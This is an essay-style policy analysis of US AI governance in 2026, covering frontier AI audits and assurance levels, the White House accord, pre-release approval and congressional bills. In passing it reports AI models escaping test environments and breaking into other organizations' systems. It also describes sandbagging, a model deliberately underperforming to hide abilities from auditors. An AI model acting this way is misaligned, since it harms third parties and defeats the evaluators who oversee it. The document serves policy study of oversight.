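By December 2026, disclosure laws were inside the Overton window for Democrats across the country, but for Republicans it depended on the state. Nearly every Republican legislator in Illinois voted for a disclosure law that included audits, while a milder bill failed in Utah after the White House objected. Overriding state laws without offering anything in return was still outside the window for the Senate, despite Trump's support.

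Combining preemption with federal rules was near the edge of the Overton window. Supporters disagreed about what the federal rules should contain, and Democrats, who had three state laws to defend, were about to take control of both chambers. Those laws will become harder to replace with a mild federal standard as their remaining requirements take effect, including the first mandatory audits of frontier developers, which begin in Illinois in 2028.

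## Independent audits of AI companies

Audits go further than disclosure because an independent body checks a company's safety claims using information that the public cannot see. In late summer 2025, California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House promising to have outsiders check their safety controls.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January between those events, is the most detailed proposal for such audits. It sets out what auditors should examine and how much to trust the results. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, leads AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test AI models and would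 gain work or influence if audits became standard.

### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify particular claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluate a company's practices against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice.

At the end of 2025, few outsiders could do either job. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They tested it once, under a confidential contract, and needed the company's goodwill to be invited back. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work was one of the few that went further.

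Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. A public chatbot may have strong safeguards while employees use an internal version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. A finding can also go out of date within days if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Safeguards on the public product do little good if a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected server.

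Several incidents in 2026 support this argument. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. An auditor who looked only at released products would have had no reason to examine the test environments where these incidents began.

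The auditors would study a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who approves releases and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposed audits would not cover AI's effects on employment or the wider economy.

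### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit deserves. A three-week review and a three-year investigation do not deserve the same trust, even if both end in a favorable report.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters switched off on request, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
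| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings, samples of training logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Carelessness, and test results that the company selected because they looked good | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, at several million dollars a year | Every model, the training data, and any decision the auditors want to examine | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply |
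| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, at several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level measures how sure the auditors are, not how safe the company is, so auditors in an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

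Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if somebody invested heavily in the necessary tools. Their cost estimates are rough, but even several million dollars is a few hours of revenue for a company that takes in $25 billion a year. Leading companies have less reason to worry about the cost than about the secrets they would have to share and the findings they might have to publish.

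### One claim at a low and a high level

Suppose a company claims that none of its models can reliably help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack.

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditors spend three weeks with the company's main model. The company switches off the filters that normally block suspicious requests so the auditors can see what the model can do. They give it hacking tests the company has never seen, read its written reasoning, and have a few experts try to get it to perform better. If the model does badly, the auditors can report that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues.

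This conclusion is much narrower than the company's claim, because it covers only one model over three weeks. The model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the company may have another model that is better at hacking and that it never mentioned.

AAL-3 auditors stay for years and can inspect every model. They study the main model's internal workings for signs of hidden ability, and software alerts them when the company changes a model already in use. They also account for the company's computing power to find out whether it has models they don't know about.

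Say the company has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The logs account for 210 million of them, leaving 6 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing hours allow about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twelfth of the 10^26 threshold in the state disclosure laws. The auditors can therefore rule out a secret training run above that threshold during those 90 days.

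The auditors cannot rule out something smaller, since six million chip-hours would be ample for giving an existing model extra training in hacking. They also trust the logs and the equipment that produces them. At AAL-4, they would verify the hardware itself and arrive without warning, much as inspectors do under an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to trust each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

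### Who pays the auditors

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and both firms collapsed after the fraud came out.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against a repeat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. People who moved between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. At AAL-2, auditors would need income from a range of clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

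The auditors would also need oversight, from a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 in response to Enron and other accounting scandals. The AI body would write standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Companies need protection too, since auditors would see valuable secrets. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The company could correct factual errors before publication. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw unfavorable conclusions. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

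### Why the idea crossed party lines

Politicians were already familiar with independent audits, which companies listed on American stock exchanges have had since the 1930s. A Republican can propose them for AI companies without sounding hostile to business. But the comparison makes AI audits sound more mature than they are. Financial auditors can check accounts against detailed rules, while nobody has agreed on comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe.

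Insurers supplied a commercial argument for audits. Some exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate how much it will cost them, and audits would give them data. The AI Underwriting Company, some of whose staff co-wrote the January paper, developed a standard for certifying AI agents. It now offers certification alongside the accounting profession's usual security examination and retests the agents every quarter, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. If businesses could buy cheaper insurance by choosing audited models, developers would face pressure to be audited without any new regulation.

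Audits also do not require a large new agency. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts, and that using private auditors keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Brundage's coauthors include Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. The coauthors did not necessarily agree with every claim, but few other AI proposals had both men's names on them.

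Under the proposal, public authorities would also set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. Republican support for this government role is doubtful, because in May 2025 the House voted to abolish the accounting board and hand its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The provision was in the same tax and spending bill as the moratorium on state AI laws.

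Even so, support for audits grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI's April list and June blueprint, the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the Illinois law all included them. The January paper probably helped by defining what an audit should involve, but legislators already had the idea, since SB 1047 had included yearly audits in 2024.

### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. "Super Intelligence" here is the administration's name for AI in general. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text, each company made four commitments:

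1. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas to watch include hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
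4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a stricter bill.

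The signatories left room for legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In July 2023 seven companies made similar non-binding commitments to the Biden White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Amazon and Microsoft were among them but did not sign the 2026 accord. The seven companies agreed to let outside experts test models before release. The accord goes further by having outsiders assess a company's controls and report to its board, and by applying those controls to models still in training.

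Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. That account explains the accord's timing better than the January paper does. The companies had just disclosed that their models were breaking into other people's computers, and the accord let both them and the president show they were doing something about it.

### The task force and its deadlines

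On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees the accounting board, during Trump's first term. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models.

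The accord had no dates. On December 3 the task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing Musk's AI business, and the White House announced the following schedule, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set it out:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
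| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before their deadline for settling the standards the auditors will check. As Stan points out, the schedule sets no date by which an auditor must finish. The wording on the board is also weaker than the rest, because the companies only "will aim" to hold that meeting, according to the Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

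### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's public remarks on AI risk changed a good deal during these months. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and he signed the accord fifteen days later. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

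The change is smaller than it looks, because these remarks are about different questions. Someone can believe that AI will not wipe out humanity, that companies should still take precautions, and that the government should not force them to. Trump accepted audits on those terms. The accord did not require him to agree with predictions of disaster, and a company could break its promise to comply without breaking the law.

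The president's signature still made it politically safer for other Republicans to call for outside checks on AI companies. In mid-September they risked contradicting him by doing so, but by October they could quote him. They do not have the same protection if they vote for compulsory audits. The White House had opposed even a disclosure bill in Utah in February, and Trump's November remarks gave no sign that it would now welcome a stronger measure.

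### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories soon went beyond the accord. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. Those examiners are government employees whom a bank cannot send away, whereas no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. But METR can publish what it finds, while bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so Anthropic has accepted more public scrutiny than a bank does.

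OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are far closer to the January proposal than the accord is, which is unsurprising because staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the proposal. They also show how few organizations can do this work. METR works inside both companies, and the other four signatories had to find auditors by the end of December. Accounting and security firms could fill the gap, but Desai warns that people who understand how models behave are not automatically qualified to assess a company's internal controls, or vice versa.

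### Did politicians adopt only the word?

A skeptic could say that the White House adopted a respected term but left out the demanding parts. Comparing the accord with the January paper shows how far that is true.

| | January paper | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors examine | The whole company, including hardware, internal models and decision-making | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work |
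| Risks | Misuse, unintended behavior, theft and social harms | Areas such as hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems |
| Standards | The company's policies, the law and industry best practice, with methods that the auditors choose | The company's own controls, with shared standards to come from regular meetings of the companies |
| Access | Defined for each assurance level, and always including non-public information | Not defined |
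| Independence | Financial disclosure, waiting periods and limits on who pays | The word "independent", without a definition |
| Frequency | Periodic, after major changes and, for some systems, continuous | Not defined |
| Who sees the results | The board in full, the public in summary | The board committee |
| Who checks the auditors | An accreditation program and an oversight body | Nobody |

The accord has some substance. Its controls cover models in training as well as finished products, so an auditor who checks them properly would have to look inside the company. Making the board responsible for repairs also follows financial auditing, in which a committee of independent directors deals with the auditor.

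The accord lacks nearly everything that would let an outsider trust an audit's result. Suppose a company hires a consultant to design its safety controls, then pays the same consultant to spend two weeks confirming that they work. The consultant tests one model with only a customer's access, and the board files the report without publishing it. The company could plausibly claim to have kept its promise, but the audit would not reach even AAL-1, which requires non-public information and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

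Desai makes the same criticism and argues that two companies could fulfill the commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but anyone can check her criticism against the text of the commitment. She proposes minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest, independent review of their work, and reports that state what they did not examine.

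The accord's lack of auditing standards is understandable in a short statement written for a signing ceremony. The companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards. Industries have sometimes asked for stricter oversight once they saw they needed public trust. American aviation leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they believed people would not fly without them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg used similar reasoning at the White House, where he stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

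In December 2026 the skeptic was still mostly right about the accord, though not about Anthropic and OpenAI. The criticism will be much weaker if the companies' January standards specify who may audit them, how much auditors can see and what auditors may publish.

### The five signs applied

| Sign | Voluntary audits | Mandatory audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who backs it | Trump and the leaders of six companies | Legislators of both parties in Illinois, and Obernolte and Trahan in Congress |
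| How far it has got | A signed accord with deadlines, and outside assessors at two companies | Law in one state, with audits from 2028, and a federal discussion draft |
| What AI companies say | All six signatories promised them | OpenAI wants them in a federal law that overrides state rules, and the accord's signatories accept that a law may make sense eventually |
| What polls show | About seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI in a 2025 Gallup survey | Wide support for safety rules in general in the same survey |
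| How opponents answer it | They call the promises vague and unenforceable | They point to missing standards, a shortage of auditors and the danger of falling behind China |

Voluntary audits were inside the Overton window for both parties by December 2026. The main criticism came from people who wanted the audits to be stricter. Politicians who supported them did not risk opposition from the industry or the president.

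Mandatory audits were inside the Overton window for Democrats. They were also politically safe for Republicans in Illinois, but near the edge of the window for Republicans in Congress, where Obernolte had proposed them only as part of a bill that would also override state laws. Requiring audits as one condition of a government license is a different and more controversial proposal.

The accord could make mandatory audits either less likely or more likely. Politicians who dislike regulation can treat the problem as solved, as Sacks did. But if all six companies have hired auditors by December 31, the companies will find it hard to argue in 2027 that a law requiring audits is impractical, and the dispute will shift to who chooses the auditors and what the auditors may publish.

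## Government approval before a model is released

Pre-release approval lets a public authority stop a company from releasing a model, whereas auditors can only report that the model is dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for such a system in May 2023, but within about a year few people in Washington would propose one. The idea returned in June 2026, when the Trump administration, which says it opposes AI licensing, made Anthropic withdraw two models. By December, members of Congress had written several bills that would let the government block a release, but none had passed either chamber.

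### From Altman's license to "disastrous"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman said he would create an agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards.

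Both parties showed interest. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. Microsoft also favored licensing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the month of the hearing, 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization. But backing the framework carried little political risk for the senators, because nobody had to vote on it.

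Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to shut out smaller rivals, which could not afford the lawyers and tests that a license would require. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, also worried that they could not recall a model if a regulator changed its mind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only required companies to report on their largest training runs. By 2024, even an advocate of AI safety rules considered a new licensing agency outside Washington's Overton window.

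A few proposals for government approval survived. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, still asked for licenses in *Vision into Action*, its recommendations on the Senate's AI roadmap. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, one of the five. The new office would have tested frontier models for extreme risks before deployment. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" in the group's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. However, Romney was retiring, and the bill expired within weeks.

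In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have reversed his position because OpenAI faced much stronger competition by then, including from China, or because the new administration disliked regulation.

### Choices in designing an approval system

"Licensing" can describe very different systems. Legislators first have to decide what triggers a review. Computing power is easy to measure, so a company knows in advance whether it meets a threshold such as the 10^26 operations in the state disclosure laws. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. A threshold based on ability targets the danger directly, but someone must test a model to learn whether the law covers it.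 Legislators must also decide whether a company needs new approval each time it updates a model or gives it new tools.

Requiring approval before release means someone has to test the models. A government agency can see classified information about threats but struggles to match the salaries that AI companies pay. Private evaluators can hire faster but need supervision. Leading AI companies have proposed a third arrangement, an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the proposal with them, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

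The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 independent attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and all of them fail. They can be 95 percent confident that the model would help in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such attempts. If malicious users later made 10,000 similar attempts, as many as 30 could succeed. On this evidence, a regulator can refuse approval if the developer must prove that the model is safe, but the company can release it if the government must prove that it is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute put the burden of proof on the developer.

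Finally, the law has to specify what happens if the tests go badly. The mildest version lets officials examine the model and offer advice. A stronger one lets them delay the release while they finish testing. Only a power to refuse release takes the final decision away from the company, and even then a right to appeal in court can make a large difference. Several of the bills that supporters and reporters described in 2026 as pre-release testing go no further than examination and advice.

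### The June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models. He had planned to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). TechTarget reported that the final order allowed the government up to 30 days with a model, down from a reported 90 in the draft.

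The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns models that are good at hacking. Agencies develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

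All of this is voluntary. The order adds that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers could decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks.

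### Amodei's aviation model

In an essay that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thanked the administration for the order and asked for much more. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that disclosure laws were the right choice while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, because a detailed law written in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work.

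By 2026, Amodei thought, the risks were clear enough to regulate. The evidence he stressed was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. He proposed treating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal had these main elements:

- Models above a computing threshold undergo mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.
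- A government agency does the testing, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects.
- The government can block or reverse a release over those four risks only, with safeguards against political favoritism.
- Companies protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

Aviation is only a partial guide to approving AI models. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets the FAA's standards before it can carry passengers, so the burden of proof is on the company. But those standards come from a century of accidents, and AI has no comparable record. Aircraft designs also change slowly, while a company can alter an AI model in days. And the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of those employees in 2020. An AI regulator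 short of experts would also be tempted to let companies check their own models.

Anthropic would gain if its rivals had to meet requirements it already met. But it would also have to submit its own most profitable products for approval, which makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate someone else.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. A company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to cut off all of them to comply with such a ban.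 The models became available again on July 1.

People in Washington disagreed about the government's motive. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, attributed the action to security fears in *What Should Be Done* (2026). A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected retaliation, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. Both motives may have played a part. The government published no standard that the models had failed, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

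On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making this "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk analysis firm RANE.

### Was this licensing?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, treats the combination of the order, the export controls and the pressure on OpenAI as licensing in practice. Think tanks with very different politics had reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation called the arrangement an involuntary approval regime in June, and the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De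 Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it "voluntary" in name only.

A normal licensing system bans releasing a product without permission, penalizes anyone who does so, and gives applicants a standard they can read, a deadline for the official's decision, and a way to appeal. The administration's version had only the penalty. Anthropic lost its best products for 19 days, and every other developer could see that the same might happen to it. For a company about to release a model with strong hacking abilities, the only prudent course was now to ask first, even though the order made this voluntary.

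The tests were classified from the start. The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary framework in early August, but The Information reported in November that it was still refusing to release them. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this approach a "shadow AI policy". Just Security, a legal publication, argued that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one without it. The administration avoided that problem by using existing export law and by making a request that OpenAI chose to accept.

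Lawfare is right about the effect on the companies, but "system" overstates what existed, because the government showed that it could stop a release without ever saying when it would. The episode is also limited evidence about the Overton window. No legislator had to vote for the power, and the president denied having created it, so its use in June does not prove that a politician could safely campaign for licensing. But it did make it hard to argue that the United States would never let officials withdraw an AI model.

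Anthropic's experience also seems to strengthen one argument against licensing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including on what models may say. But this risk applies at least as much to unwritten rules as to a statute, which could set deadlines, make the standard public and let a judge overrule the president. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argued that licensing could become a barrier that protects established firms from newcomers.

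### Two shocks

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". The models were still in testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the incident. Legislators still treated it as a reason for stronger control over frontier models in general.

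In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out that week. On September 12, Amodei said that the industry must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said no industry or chief executive had ever asked him for regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

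*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, as writing that "the AI policy window is open, for now". Lehane was using "policy window" in Kingdon's sense, and the window was short because Congress had about three weeks of work left before the November elections.

### The Senate talks

The bill with the best chance of passing came from three influential senators: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Gold's sources called it the only viable option before 2027.

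A draft Senate AI bill would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that negotiators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would override state AI laws.

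California's SB 1047 was also based on a duty of care, but it did not let any official block a release. Two years after the governor vetoed it, Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign against state AI rules, was negotiating over a federal bill that might go further than SB 1047.

The talks broke down over how strong the federal rules had to be and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations and raised concerns publicly (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

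On September 29, Senators Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The senators had not published a text.

### Bills that offered testing or a shutdown

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The department would look for dangers such as loss of control. The bill is milder than the licensing framework the two senators published in 2023, because a company that cooperates would not need a favorable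 result to release its model. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and asked for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two ways to give the government early access to AI models. One, the Secure AI Development Act of July 2026, would require companies to give the NSA a model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a licensing regime, since the NSA would only offer guidance that the company could ignore. The minimum fine for withholding a model would be $100,000 a day. A leading AI company takes in that much within minutes, so a court would have to impose a fine well above the minimum to deter it.

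Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access. On September 29, the day the companies signed the White House accord, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. But it puts one senator on record as having stopped it, which may be partly why Warner made the request five weeks before an election.

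Two other bills would require a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit a model's abilities, restrict access to it, suspend it or shut it down. A company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day. These powers apply mainly after release, and a shutdown order would not affect copies that had been stolen or that users had already downloaded.

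Kennedy, who had asked Altman for ideas in 2023, wrote a bill that would increase public control over a company only slightly, since the company alone would decide when to use the switch. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), he told Everett and Gold that passing a broader AI bill before the elections "would be impossible".

### The FRONTIER Act and the December bills

Obernolte and Trahan turned their June discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk, and it kept the draft's three-year preemption. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, but other Democrats disliked the preemption. Trahan told a Washington gathering in September that the bill should "just be the start". She also said it would put responsibility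 for AI safety where the public could see it, a criticism of the administration's secret testing.

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two other proposals from early December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

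Schiff's bill goes furthest. It would create a true licensing regime, in which a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Altman requested something close to this in 2023. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had called in September for a new agency and for new models to be certified.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and that Anthropic called the wording on state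 laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

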